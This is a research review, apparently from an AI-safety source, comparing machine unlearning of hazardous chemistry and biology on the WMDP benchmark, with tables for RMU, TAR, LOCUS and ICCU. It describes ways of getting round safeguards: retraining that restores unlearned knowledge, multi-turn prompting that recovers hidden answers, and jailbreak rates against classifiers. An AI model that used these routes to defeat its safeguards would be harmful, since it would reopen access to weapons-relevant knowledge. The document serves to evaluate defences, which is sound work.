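Pan and Wang saved work by using existing RMU models instead of training their own. For Zephyr-7B they downloaded the model that Li and colleagues had released, and for Llama-3-8B they used one from a separate 2024 paper. Researchers who reuse models this way can only study the removal of subjects that someone else chose.

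Published baselines have a similar effect. A paper that proposes a new unlearning method has to show that the method beats existing ones, preferably on a test that other researchers recognise. Koh and colleagues compare their method with seven others on WMDP, and Yang and colleagues apply their approach to seven existing methods. Both groups build on OpenUnlearning, a shared code library for such comparisons. Chemistry has almost no published results to compare against, so researchers testing a new method there would also have to run and tune all the old ones.

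Computing time is not much of an obstacle. For each method, Yang and colleagues trained six versions of Zephyr-7B on WMDP, which took between 6.7 and 7.6 hours on a graphics processor. All seven methods took about 48 hours. If chemistry took about as long as the other two subjects, one researcher with one processor could run chemistry baselines for every method over a weekend. Most of the extra work is preparing suitable text and deciding whether it is safe to share. That takes a chemist's time, which a machine learning group may not have.

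Cybersecurity provides some of the best evidence for inertia. Koh and colleagues' small model scored only 35.8% on WMDP-Cyber before unlearning, less than 11 points above guessing, and between 28.6% and 31.3% after each of the eight methods. Koh and colleagues note how little the scores vary, which makes it hard to tell which method is better. They probably included cybersecurity because people who use WMDP usually do, and chemistry could hardly have been much less informative.

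Meanwhile, research on biology unlearning has become quite detailed. Pan and Wang tested a version of Llama-3-8B that had been unlearned with gradient ascent, which trains a model to give a low probability to the text it is meant to forget. The model scored 25.0% on WMDP-Bio, the score expected from guessing. They then told the model whenever an answer was wrong and asked it to try again. Counting the corrected answers, its score rose to 59.2%.

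Some of that gain needs no knowledge, because a model that rules out its wrong answer and guesses among the other three would score about 50%. But this model changed only 58% of its wrong answers, and by calculation nearly four fifths of the changed answers were right. With RMU, the score rose only from 26.9% to 31.9%, and about 39% of the changed answers were right, compared with 33% for guessing. Pan and Wang warn that the RMU model may have become unresponsive rather than truly forgotten the material.

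This kind of follow-up distinguishes hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, and it requires a model that has already been through unlearning. Each such study gives later work on biology, but not chemistry, more results to compare with, which makes biology more attractive for the next study.

WMDP-Chem would make a good control for biology unlearning, since a precise method should leave scores on it intact, as RMU did in 2024. Its 408 questions take very little time to run. Koh and colleagues report only biology, cybersecurity and overall MMLU scores for their WMDP experiments, so a reader can't tell whether their method also damages knowledge of hazardous chemistry.

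Inertia explains why the gap lasted, but it can't explain how the gap began, because Li and colleagues had no earlier WMDP papers to imitate. They wrote chemistry questions at considerable expense and then decided not to apply unlearning to chemistry.

### Does chemical harm rank below biological harm?

Perhaps they cared less about chemical weapons. Their paper contains some evidence for this. In two answers in an appendix on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), they say their work aims to reduce the danger from biological and cyber weapons. They mention a pandemic that could cause civilisation to collapse, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that could make a war between great powers more likely. They do not mention chemical weapons in either answer.

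Li and colleagues applied the same logic to their biology questions, concentrating on agents that can spread from person to person and including only some material on deadly agents that do not, such as anthrax. Like anthrax, chemical agents harm the people exposed to them, but the harm does not multiply from one victim to the next. WMDP-Chem also covers explosives, whose effects are even more local.

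This explanation fits the choice of subjects better than the stated one. It accounts for leaving out chemistry but not biology or cybersecurity, whereas a concern about losing useful knowledge should have counted against cybersecurity too. It is still an inference, because Li and colleagues never link their views on catastrophe to the decision about chemistry.

AI companies' safety frameworks do not openly rank chemistry below biology. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a single category for biological and chemical risk, and a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats of either kind. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* listed only biosecurity in its first version, in May 2024, and replaced it in February 2025 with a category that also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *International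 AI Safety Report*, an official assessment, also treats biological and chemical weapons together.

Companies that put chemical and biological risks in one category can still put much more work into biology. OpenAI illustrates its highest risk level, "Critical", with a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens. Anthropic stated in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it did not run its own chemical risk evaluations because it was prioritizing biological ones. These documents date from 2024 and 2025, so they are better evidence about the period when the gap formed than about what each company does today.

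The main argument for putting biology first is that a pandemic could kill far more people than a chemical attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI assistance created a 10% chance over some period of a chemical attack that kills 100 people, and a 0.01% chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million. The expected number of deaths is 10 from the chemical attack and 1,000 from the pandemic. The pandemic's expected toll would remain higher as long as its probability was above one in a million. The case for putting biology first is therefore hard to reject for anyone who thinks AI could plausibly help cause a pandemic.

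One argument against ranking chemical risks low is that chemical weapons have killed far more people in the past half century than biological weapons have. But governments caused most of those deaths, as in Halabja in 1988, when Iraqi forces killed thousands of people. A government with its own weapons programme does not need a chatbot, so these cases are weak evidence about the risk from AI.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, a private group that tried both biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s, is a closer parallel. Its biological attempts are not known to have killed anyone, while its nerve agent attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands. One group is thin evidence, but it suggests that a small organisation may find a chemical attack easier to carry out than a biological one. If so, the first serious case of AI-assisted harm could well be chemical, even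 if biology remains the larger danger.

Another argument for a low ranking is that lack of knowledge isn't the main thing stopping a chemical attacker. Li and colleagues emphasise how hard it is to obtain materials without attracting attention and to work outside a regulated laboratory, and a model's advice does not supply materials or a laboratory.

However, Li and colleagues reject the same objection about biology. They argue that automation and outsourcing may make laboratory work easier to obtain, that some knowledge helps people get around physical obstacles, and that knowledge of more dangerous agents raises the expected harm even when obstacles remain. These arguments are not specific to biology, so anyone who accepts them there should at least take them seriously for chemistry.

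Physical controls still work better for chemical weapons than for biological ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists controlled chemicals in schedules and provides for inspections. Biology has no equivalent inspection system, and Li and colleagues call for basic measures such as universal screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It is reasonable to worry more about what a model knows about biology, where there are fewer other barriers to misuse.

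The priorities explanation seems plausible for 2024, and ranking biology first seems defensible. But that ranking only explains why researchers would work on chemistry second. It doesn't explain why they would run dozens of experiments on biology, many on small models that pose no danger, before running a handful on chemistry.

### Other safeguards that cover chemistry

Developers might also have felt less need for chemistry unlearning because they had other protections. The most relevant are classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers.

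Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. A language model generates many example conversations from the list, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the main model's answer as it is being written and can stop it partway through.

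Chemical weapons were a central example in this work. The forbidden topics included help with controlled chemicals, but ordinary chemistry was allowed. In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary user traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

A classifier seems well suited to chemistry if Li and colleagues were right to worry that unlearning would remove useful knowledge. It leaves the main model's weights alone, so it can't make the model worse at pharmacology or materials science. It can wrongly block a harmless question, but the developer can correct that by changing the list and retraining the classifier, which is much smaller than the main model. The developer can also switch the classifier off for a vetted chemist.

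The same kind of classifier also works for biology, though, and developers have used it there at least as much. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes a monitor whose first stage checks whether a conversation concerns biology. Good classifiers may well have made companies less interested in unlearning generally. But they would explain the gap between the two subjects only if they worked better for chemistry, and there is little sign that they do.

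Classifiers also don't protect models that people can download, because the classifier runs on the developer's servers and anyone with the weights can run the model without it. The models that Koh, Pan and Yang and their colleagues unlearned are all downloadable, so such a classifier could not have replaced unlearning in any of their experiments.

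## What happens when unlearning is aimed at chemistry?

Unlearning aimed at chemistry has usually worked about as well as in biology, judging by WMDP scores. In 2024, RMU lowered the WMDP-Chem score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 47.8% to 27.5%, close to chance. But there are few such experiments, and none of those described here reports separately how much ordinary chemistry knowledge the model lost.

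### The 2024 tests on Llama-3-8B

The first of these results come from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Several of them had also worked on *The WMDP Benchmark*, which had left chemistry out of the original experiments earlier that year. Their main interest was TAR (tampering attack resistance), a method meant to stop people from training removed knowledge back into a model. They compared it with other methods, running each on Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

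In the table, "kept MMLU" is the score on MMLU subjects unrelated to the target. "Retrained" is the WMDP score after further training meant to restore the knowledge, averaged over 26 training runs in biology and 24 in chemistry.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | Kept MMLU | Bio, retrained | WMDP-Chem | Kept MMLU | Chem, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 47.8 | 68.2 | 47.8 |
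| RMU | 31.2 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 27.5 | 67.6 | 46.0 |
| LLMU | 29.9 | 65.5 | 61.3 | 30.1 | 67.0 | 44.3 |
| Max Entropy | 33.2 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 45.7 |
| Min Posterior | 50.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 49.5 | 66.8 | 47.5 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 54.7 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 56.5 | 27.1 |

RMU did at least as well on chemistry as on biology. It removed 89% of above-chance accuracy in chemistry and 86% in biology. The MMLU score, which measures retained knowledge, fell by 0.6 points after chemistry unlearning and 1.5 points after biology unlearning. For RMU, Tamirisa and colleagues used the forget sets that Li and colleagues had released for biology and cybersecurity, and a private text collection for chemistry.

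LLMU also worked on chemistry and came close to RMU, which is surprising because it had done poorly on Zephyr-7B in an earlier paper. Tamirisa and colleagues changed how LLMU protects harmless knowledge, using ordinary next-word training on the retain set, and searched for good settings. They also used a different model, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

Max Entropy and Min Posterior are simple methods that Tamirisa and colleagues designed for comparison. Max Entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next words when it reads hazardous text. Min Posterior trains it to give a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Neither lowered the chemistry score. It rose by about two points with each method, which is small enough to be sampling error.

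Min Posterior was weak everywhere. It left biology at 50.4% and lowered cybersecurity only from 46.4% to 41.8%, so its failure on chemistry isn't very informative. Max Entropy's failure on chemistry is harder to explain, because it lowered biology to 33.2% and cybersecurity to 28.7%.

Tamirisa and colleagues do not discuss this result. The chemistry text can't be the whole problem, because LLMU succeeded with the same forget and retain sets. Max Entropy may have made the model uncertain about passages that resembled the forget set without affecting how it answered exam questions. Both failed methods also have a natural stopping point. Max Entropy stops changing the model once the probabilities are even, and Min Posterior skips words that already have a very low probability. LLMU trains the model away from the text without such a limit, so it may have done more damage. This is a guess, and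 the settings could also be the cause, since Tamirisa and colleagues describe one best combination for these methods and no separate one for chemistry.

Tamirisa and colleagues did adjust RMU for each subject. They set its "unlearning coefficient" to 20 for biology, 30 for cybersecurity and 50 for chemistry, and kept the retain loss weight at 700 for all three. The coefficient is probably the constant c, which sets how far RMU pushes activations on hazardous text. If so, the target for chemistry was two and a half times as far away as the one for biology. Chemistry may have needed the stronger push, or they may not have tried a weaker one. Either way, someone who copied the biology settings might have got a worse result on chemistry and attributed it to the subject rather than the settings.

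They also adapted two older methods that other researchers had developed for much smaller or different models. MLAC-AR lowered the chemistry score to 29.9%, but it also lowered the score on the MMLU subjects the model was meant to retain from 68.2% to 47.8%. SOPHON-AR left the model scoring near chance on everything. Both methods did similar damage in the biology runs, so these results show only that the methods transfer badly to language models.

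### What the kept score leaves out

The MMLU score of 67.6% after RMU probably doesn't measure chemistry knowledge, because Tamirisa and colleagues computed it after dropping the MMLU subjects related to the target. They don't list the dropped subjects, but these must have differed between biology and chemistry, because the same model before unlearning scores 67.3% in one column and 68.2% in the other. MMLU includes high-school chemistry and college chemistry, which are the obvious subjects to drop when the target is chemistry.

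Dropping them makes sense for checking that a model can still do law, history and mathematics, but it hides the loss most likely to matter to a chemist. The college chemistry score could have collapsed here, as the virology score did on Zephyr-7B, without showing up in the table.

Restoring the two subjects to the average would hardly have helped, because a 20-point fall in both would lower it by only 0.7 points. The two scores have to be reported separately, as the virology score was in 2024. Testing a finished model on both subjects takes very little time and would address much of the original worry about chemistry.

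The biology column has the same gap, so the comparison between the two subjects is fair within that limit. It shows that RMU can lower the hazardous-knowledge score in either subject without much harm to distant subjects. It doesn't show whether unlearning biology or unlearning chemistry does more harm to closely related subjects.

### LOCUS

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, November 2026) reports more recent chemistry results. It presents LOCUS, a method that edits only the parts of a model that knowledge of a hazardous subject seems to depend on.

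The first stage finds those parts. Das and Roy pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on a similar topic, run the model on both, and copy one component's activations from the harmless run into the hazardous one. If the model's preference for the right answer drops, the model was relying on that component. They also copy activations in the opposite direction, keep the highest-scoring fifth of components, and mark roughly 1% of the weights inside them as editable.

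The second stage compares the activations for the paired questions and finds the few directions in which they differ most. It discards whatever overlaps with directions active on harmless text, then edits the weights so that they respond less to the rest. The third stage trains the model for 100 more steps to fail on hazardous questions. This training can change only the editable weights, and Das and Roy filter out most of the changes that would affect harmless text.

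Each subject was a separate target on three models: Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct. The last column averages the percentage of its original performance that each model kept on five general tests, including MMLU.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Chem | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8 → 37.8 | 61.7 → 39.9 | 59.9 → 38.9 | 95.8% |
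| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 60.9 → 39.0 | 58.1 → 40.6 | 57.2 → 40.0 | 95.1% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 58.6 → 39.8 | 56.3 → 41.4 | 55.1 → 40.8 | 95.5% |

Chemistry accuracy ended about one point above biology on every model, after starting four or five points below it. On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS removed 60% of above-chance accuracy in chemistry, 68% in biology and 59% in cybersecurity, so chemistry is not unusual here. The three simpler methods that Das and Roy ran for comparison gave similar results, with chemistry ending between 0.3 and 1.9 points above biology in all nine cases.

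None of these scores is close to what random guessing would produce. RMU brought scores much closer to that level on Llama-3-8B, in both subjects. Das and Roy chose the gentlest settings that achieved at least 90% of the largest drop they could get, so more aggressive settings would probably not have lowered the scores much further.

The first stage also offers some evidence that hazardous chemistry isn't spread more thinly through a model than hazardous biology, at least as measured by how much of the effect comes from the top tenth of components. In Qwen3-8B, those components accounted for 30.6% of the measured effect in chemistry and 29.8% in biology. In each of the other two models, the two figures also differed by less than a percentage point.

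### How selective was LOCUS?

Das and Roy tested each unlearned model on all three subjects. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Subject removed | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Chem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| Biology | 37.8 | 61.2 | 59.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 64.1 | 39.9 | 59.1 |
| Chemistry | 64.3 | 61.0 | 38.9 |

Removing chemistry lowered the model's score by half a point in biology and 0.7 points in cybersecurity. Across all three models, no score in an untargeted subject fell by more than 0.8 points.

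This table helps with a weakness in the design. Unlike RMU's inventors, Das and Roy trained on the WMDP questions themselves. They used 20% of each subject's questions to find the relevant components, 30% to find the directions, 30% for the final training and the remaining 20% for testing. The test questions weren't used in the earlier steps, but they had the same writers and format as the questions that were, so LOCUS could have taught the models to fail at this kind of question without removing much knowledge.

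LOCUS did not break the models' ability to answer four-choice questions, or hazardous-sounding ones in general, because scores on the untargeted subjects would have fallen too. But the models may have learned to fail on questions that resemble WMDP-Chem while still being able to use the same facts when writing a paragraph. Testing for that requires asking about the same knowledge in a different form. Das and Roy used linear probes to look for leftover knowledge inside Qwen3-8B and found much less after LOCUS than after the simpler methods, but they report this only for biology.

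They don't report a score for ordinary chemistry either. This is a pity, because the paired questions suit the problem well. Each hazardous chemistry question is paired with a harmless one from the same technical field, so the method is designed to separate dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry. The five general tests can't show whether it succeeded. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell from 67.4% to 64.9%, but without a breakdown by subject, nobody can tell whether chemistry fell more than other subjects.

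The exact numbers may also be unreliable. A fifth of WMDP-Chem is about 82 questions, so each question is worth 1.2 points, and scores on different random sets of that size would typically differ by around five points. Das and Roy write that they drew a new split for each of their three runs, yet Qwen3-8B's chemistry score before unlearning varied by only 0.4 points. If the runs had all used the same questions, it should not have varied at all, because the scoring involves no randomness. Their biology score for Qwen3-8B before unlearning is also over 11 points lower than the 76.2% that Ling and colleagues measured. Das and Roy did not release their code with the paper, so other researchers can't easily explain these discrepancies.

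### Removing all three subjects in a row

Pan and Wang left chemistry out of their study of multi-turn conversations but included it in a second paper, *ICCU* (2026), about a developer who receives one removal request after another. They applied five weight-changing methods to biology, then cybersecurity, then chemistry, and tested the models at the end.

| Method | Qwen3-14B: Bio | Chem | MMLU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: Bio | Chem | MMLU |
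|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 59.1 | 74.7 | 69.7 | 51.5 | 60.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.5 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.2 |
| NPO | 26.3 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| RMU | 46.1 | 39.9 | 59.9 | 29.3 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| LUNAR | 44.8 | 38.5 | 61.2 | 28.1 | 24.8 | 27.8 |
| O³ | 25.6 | 23.0 | 61.9 | 25.6 | 23.2 | 49.8 |

NPO is a gentler version of gradient ascent. Both damaged the models so badly that their low chemistry scores mean little. LUNAR pushes activations on hazardous text towards those the model produces when it responds that it can't answer. O³ trains a small add-on for each unlearning request and uses a detector to set how strongly the add-on applies to each question. It did best, reducing chemistry scores to chance while Qwen3-14B still scored 61.9% on MMLU, a drop of almost 13 points. Because of the detector, O³ may be withholding some of the knowledge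 instead of removing it.

On Qwen3-14B, RMU and LUNAR again had similar effects on biology and chemistry. RMU removed 61% of the model's above-chance accuracy in biology and 56% in chemistry. The training order slightly favored chemistry unlearning, which came last, so no later round could undo its result.

The order also makes it impossible to tell how much unlearning chemistry reduced general performance, because Pan and Wang report MMLU only after all three rounds. After three rounds of RMU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 26.4% on MMLU, which is close to chance. Tamirisa and colleagues used RMU to remove only chemistry from the same model, and it lost 0.6 points on a slightly narrower set of subjects. Repeated rounds and different settings probably explain most of that difference, so the 26.4% score is not a fair measure of the effect of chemistry unlearning.

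Pan and Wang's method, ICCU, leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it refuses questions rather than unlearning the knowledge. It sorts the questions to be blocked into groups of similar ones, has a language model write a refusal rule for each group, and checks every incoming query against the nearest rules. The filter version on Qwen3-14B refused 95.3% of chemistry questions, 96.0% of biology questions and only 3.3% of MMLU questions. The high refusal rates are less impressive because Pan and Wang drew the rules from the same WMDP questions they used in the test.

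Pan and Wang do report the subjects separately in one side experiment, which varied the number of rules and the model that measures similarity between texts. With about a dozen rules for each subject, the filter refused 86% to 91% of biology questions but 62% to 86% of chemistry questions. Their conclusion that a small number of rules is enough seems right for biology, but chemistry clearly benefited from more, perhaps because its questions are more varied.

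In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained on biology and cybersecurity text and reported scores only for those two subjects. The paper can be mistaken for another chemistry experiment because they write that they focus on unlearning WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Chem, but "Chem" is probably a slip for "Cyber".

The models in these chemistry experiments are fairly small, with at most 14 billion weights, and none scored above 60% on WMDP-Chem before unlearning. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, four open models scored between 64.6% and 76.5%. The unlearning experiments offer no direct evidence about removing chemistry knowledge from models that score this high. RMU's record in biology is mixed on newer models, so the chemistry results may not carry over either.

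### Does the removal last?

RMU's effect did not last in either subject. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, further training raised the average WMDP-Chem score from 27.5% back to 46.0%, compared with 47.8% before unlearning. The biology score rose from 31.2% to 64.9%, compared with 70.5% before unlearning. The model regained 91% of its lost score in chemistry and 86% in biology. LLMU did slightly better, with the model regaining 80% in chemistry and 77% in biology.

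The chemistry average is so close to the original score that most of the 24 training runs must have restored nearly all of the lost performance. Some runs used only harmless text, some used hazardous text, and others used a mixture.

For biology and cybersecurity, there is more direct evidence that training on harmless text can be enough to restore unlearned knowledge. Doshi and Stickland trained unlearned models on ordinary web pages. A Llama-3-8B-Instruct model treated with RMU had scored 10.8% on WMDP-Bio, below chance because it often failed to name any of the four options. After the extra training it scored 72.0%, slightly more than the original model's 71.0%. Ordinary web pages are unlikely to have taught the model that much specialised biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The quick return of chemistry knowledge suggests that RMU hides that knowledge in the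 weights too, although training on hazardous text can't show whether the model recovered the knowledge or learned it anew.

TAR resisted retraining much better. It first scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. It then repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model on such text and adjusts the weights so that the simulated retraining fails. After the real retraining, the chemistry score was 27.1%, slightly lower than before, while the biology score rose from 28.1% to 35.2%.

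Chemistry had an easier test than biology, which may partly explain why it looks easier to protect on these figures. Some of the biology runs used a second hazardous corpus that was not used in TAR's training. Tamirisa and colleagues couldn't obtain an equally good second corpus for chemistry or cybersecurity, so they left out the equivalent runs for those subjects.

TAR lowered the score on the MMLU subjects the model was meant to keep by 11.7 points in the chemistry run and 12.6 in the biology run. Where it kept hazardous knowledge from returning, the retrained model also did badly on general subjects, so part of the apparent resistance comes from retraining breaking the model. Harmless retraining can still work. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the chemistry-protected model on economics, its economics score rose from 58.6% to 62.8%, and its hazardous chemistry score stayed near chance.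 The protection was less reliable in longer attacks, where the outcome depended on the order of the training text.

LOCUS slows the return of knowledge but doesn't prevent it. In a retraining test on Qwen3-8B, the biology score rose from 37.8% to 58.4% after LOCUS, while a model treated with plain gradient ascent recovered almost completely, from 38.9% to 64.5%. Das and Roy ran this test on all three of their models but only for biology, although their main results give chemistry and the other two subjects equal space.

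## How much of the gap comes from the chemistry test itself?

Much of the apparent gap comes from how people read WMDP-Chem scores. Models start with lower scores in chemistry than in biology, so their chemistry scores have less room to fall. Correcting for this shows that RMU removed about the same share of measurable knowledge in both subjects. LOCUS still removed somewhat less in chemistry, but the test has too few questions for such a small difference to be reliable. The test also mixes hazardous details with more general science, so it is hard to tell from a low score which kind of knowledge a model has lost.

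### Why raw falls mislead

A four-choice score combines knowledge and luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest. It gets a quarter of its guesses right, so its score as a percentage is

score = 100k + 25(1 − k) = 25 + 75k

and therefore k = (score − 25) / 75.

When Tamirisa and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, k fell from 30% to 3% in chemistry (from about 124 of the 408 questions to about 14) and from 61% to 8% in biology. Above-chance accuracy is proportional to k, so it fell by the same share.

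| Method and model | Subject | Score, before and after | Fall | Starting score minus 25 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biology | 70.5 → 31.2 | 39.3 | 45.5 | 86% |
| RMU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Chemistry | 47.8 → 27.5 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 89% |
| LOCUS, Qwen3-8B | Biology | 64.8 → 37.8 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 68% |
| LOCUS, Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 59.9 → 38.9 | 21.0 | 34.9 | 60% |

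RMU was half as effective in chemistry as in biology when measured by the raw fall in test score, but slightly more effective when measured by the share removed, so it would be wrong here to call RMU "less effective" on chemistry.

For LOCUS, the correction narrows the difference but doesn't close it. The same calculation gives 61% for biology and 53% for chemistry on Gemma-3-4B-IT, and 56% and 48% on Phi-4-mini-instruct. At face value, LOCUS was about eight points less effective on chemistry than on biology on every model. But biology is the exception, since the chemistry and cybersecurity shares are within a point of each other on all three models.

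Raw score drops are just as misleading within a single subject. RMU and LOCUS lowered their models' chemistry scores by almost the same amount, 20.3 and 21.0 points, but RMU left almost none of its model's original margin above chance, while LOCUS left two fifths.

However, the share becomes unstable when the starting score is low. If a model starts at 30%, a one-point change in its final score moves the share by 20 points. The share can also exceed 100% if the final score falls below chance. In Pan and Wang's experiments, O³ lowered Qwen3-14B's chemistry score from 59.1% to 23.0%, slightly below chance, which gives a share of 106%.

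### How much could be luck?

The 408 chemistry questions are a sample of all the questions that their writers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a score p, written as a fraction, on n questions, the usual size of this error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 47.8% on the 408 chemistry questions, with a standard error of 2.5 points, and 70.5% on the 1,273 biology questions, with a standard error of 1.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a chemistry score is uncertain by almost five points in each direction. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* reports similar intervals of about ±4.2 to ±4.6 points for chemistry and about ±2 for biology and cybersecurity.

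The error in the share removed is larger, because dividing by a small number magnifies it. If the errors in the scores before and after unlearning are independent, the standard error of RMU's share is about 10 points in chemistry and 3 in biology. RMU's three-point lead in chemistry is well within that error. The true chemistry share could be from about 70% to complete removal, so the result rules out a failure on chemistry but not a modest disadvantage.

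The LOCUS results are much less certain because Das and Roy tested on only about 82 chemistry questions, which gives a standard error of 5.4 points. The final chemistry and biology scores differ by about one point on each model, less than one chemistry question is worth.

When results are expressed as shares, the standard error on a single test set of this size is about 17 points for chemistry, 8 for biology, and 18 for the difference between them. Averaging over three different test sets would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 11 points, which is still larger than the observed difference of eight points.

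The gap appears on all three models, and with the simpler methods that Das and Roy ran for comparison, but all of these results come from the same questions. If these happened to include a few chemistry questions that are unusually hard to unlearn, chemistry would look worse each time. The repeated result is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent experiments would be.

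RMU doesn't use up any test questions in training, which is a real advantage for a subject with so few.

### The spread in the LOCUS scores

Das and Roy report much smaller error bars than these, giving Qwen3-8B's chemistry score as 59.9 ± 0.4 before unlearning and 38.9 ± 1.0 after. They explain that the error bars show variation between three runs with different random seeds and leave out the uncertainty due to the number of questions. The total uncertainty in the chemistry score before unlearning is therefore much larger than ±0.4.

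The 0.4 spread also matches neither of the paper's descriptions of how the questions were divided. One passage mentions "a fixed seed". If that means all three runs used the same division, the spread should be zero. Another describes a new division for each seed, which should usually produce a spread of several points.

Three scores on 82 questions can't have a spread of 0.4. If two runs agree and the third differs by a single question, the spread is already about 0.6. Small numerical differences between computers can't explain the 0.4, because changing even one borderline answer moves the score by 1.2 points.

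Das and Roy may have computed the starting scores on a larger set of questions or made a reporting mistake. This uncertainty is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points between subjects, though it doesn't show that LOCUS fails on chemistry.

### What the 408 questions cover

Li and colleagues divide WMDP-Chem into eight categories, most of which correspond to stages in making and using a weapon.

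| Category | Questions | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 127 | 31% |
| Synthesis | 78 | 19% |
| Deployment mechanisms | 65 | 16% |
| Miscellaneous | 42 | 10% |
| Sourcing and procurement | 41 | 10% |
| Analysis and verification | 21 | 5% |
| Purification | 19 | 5% |
| Bypassing detection | 15 | 4% |

The categories cover explosives as well as chemical weapons, and Li and colleagues don't say how many questions concern each. A forget set about toxic agents might do little to a model's knowledge of explosives. The model would then still answer explosives questions correctly, making chemistry look resistant to unlearning simply because the forget set left out part of the subject. Tamirisa and colleagues describe their private chemistry text only as hazardous chemical security content, so outsiders can't check whether it covers both topics.

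The largest category causes a different problem because it covers basic science about the materials and makes up nearly a third of the test. The closest equivalent in WMDP-Cyber, "background knowledge", accounts for 271 of 1,987 questions, or 14%. WMDP-Bio has no such category, although some of its 228 questions on dual-use virology may be fairly basic.

Suppose a model scores 60% in every category, and a perfectly selective method removes everything except the general knowledge. The model still scores 60% on the 127 general-knowledge questions but only 25% on the other 281. Its overall score is 36%, and the share removed is 69%. A developer who wanted to keep that basic science would consider this result ideal, but judged by the score alone, unlearning would look incomplete. LOCUS removed 60% from a model that started at almost exactly this score, which could mean that it came close to this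 ideal or that it removed some knowledge from every category.

RMU's 89% is too high for that explanation. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct's above-chance accuracy was spread evenly across the categories, removing everything except the general knowledge would have accounted for only 69%, so RMU must also have removed about two thirds of the general knowledge. This estimate is rough because the sampling error is 10 points, but it suggests that the lowest WMDP-Chem scores come partly from losing ordinary facts about the materials. A score near 25% is therefore not necessarily better than one near 36%.

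Separate scores for the 127 general questions and the other 281 would help to settle this, but Tamirisa and colleagues report only a single chemistry score for each model, as do Das and Roy. The standard errors would be about 4 points for the general questions and 3 for the others, small enough to detect a large difference. Smaller categories are less useful on their own because their standard errors are larger, about 11 points for the 19 questions on purification.

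### Answers that a model can guess

WMDP-Chem is multiple choice, so it tests whether a model can recognise a right answer, which is easier than producing one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the benchmark also doesn't test whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation.

A model can answer some questions from the wording of the choices alone, without having to recognize the fact being tested. The best measurements of this are for biology. O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer choices from WMDP-Bio without the questions. All three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20.

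*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) identifies some of the clues. The longest choice is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, slightly less than the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues found. Choices such as "All of the above" are usually correct, and Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, tends to pick them whatever the other choices are. The model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the choices. It still answered 39 of them correctly in every order after the experimenters removed the question.

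The evidence is much thinner for cybersecurity. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines how an attack meant to restore knowledge affected an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 28 WMDP-Cyber questions. Accuracy rose on 21 of them, and the correct answer was the longest choice in 52% of those 21, compared with only one of the other seven. If the pattern is real, some of what looks like recovered knowledge is a recovered ability to guess, but 28 questions are too few to be confident.

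None of these three papers gives a figure for WMDP-Chem, which could change how well chemistry unlearning seems to work. The calculation of how much knowledge was removed assumes that a model with no chemistry knowledge scores 25%. If clues in the wording would get such a model to 35%, then Qwen3-8B started 24.9 points above the real floor instead of 34.9, and LOCUS removed 84% of its chemistry knowledge instead of 60%. The 35% is hypothetical, but always picking the longest choice scores well above that in biology.

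After LOCUS, every model scored between 37% and 42% in every subject. In biology, a model could do at least as well by always picking the longest answer, so these models may have lost more knowledge than their scores suggest. RMU lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's chemistry score to 27.5%, so if WMDP-Chem has similar clues, RMU also stopped the model from using them.

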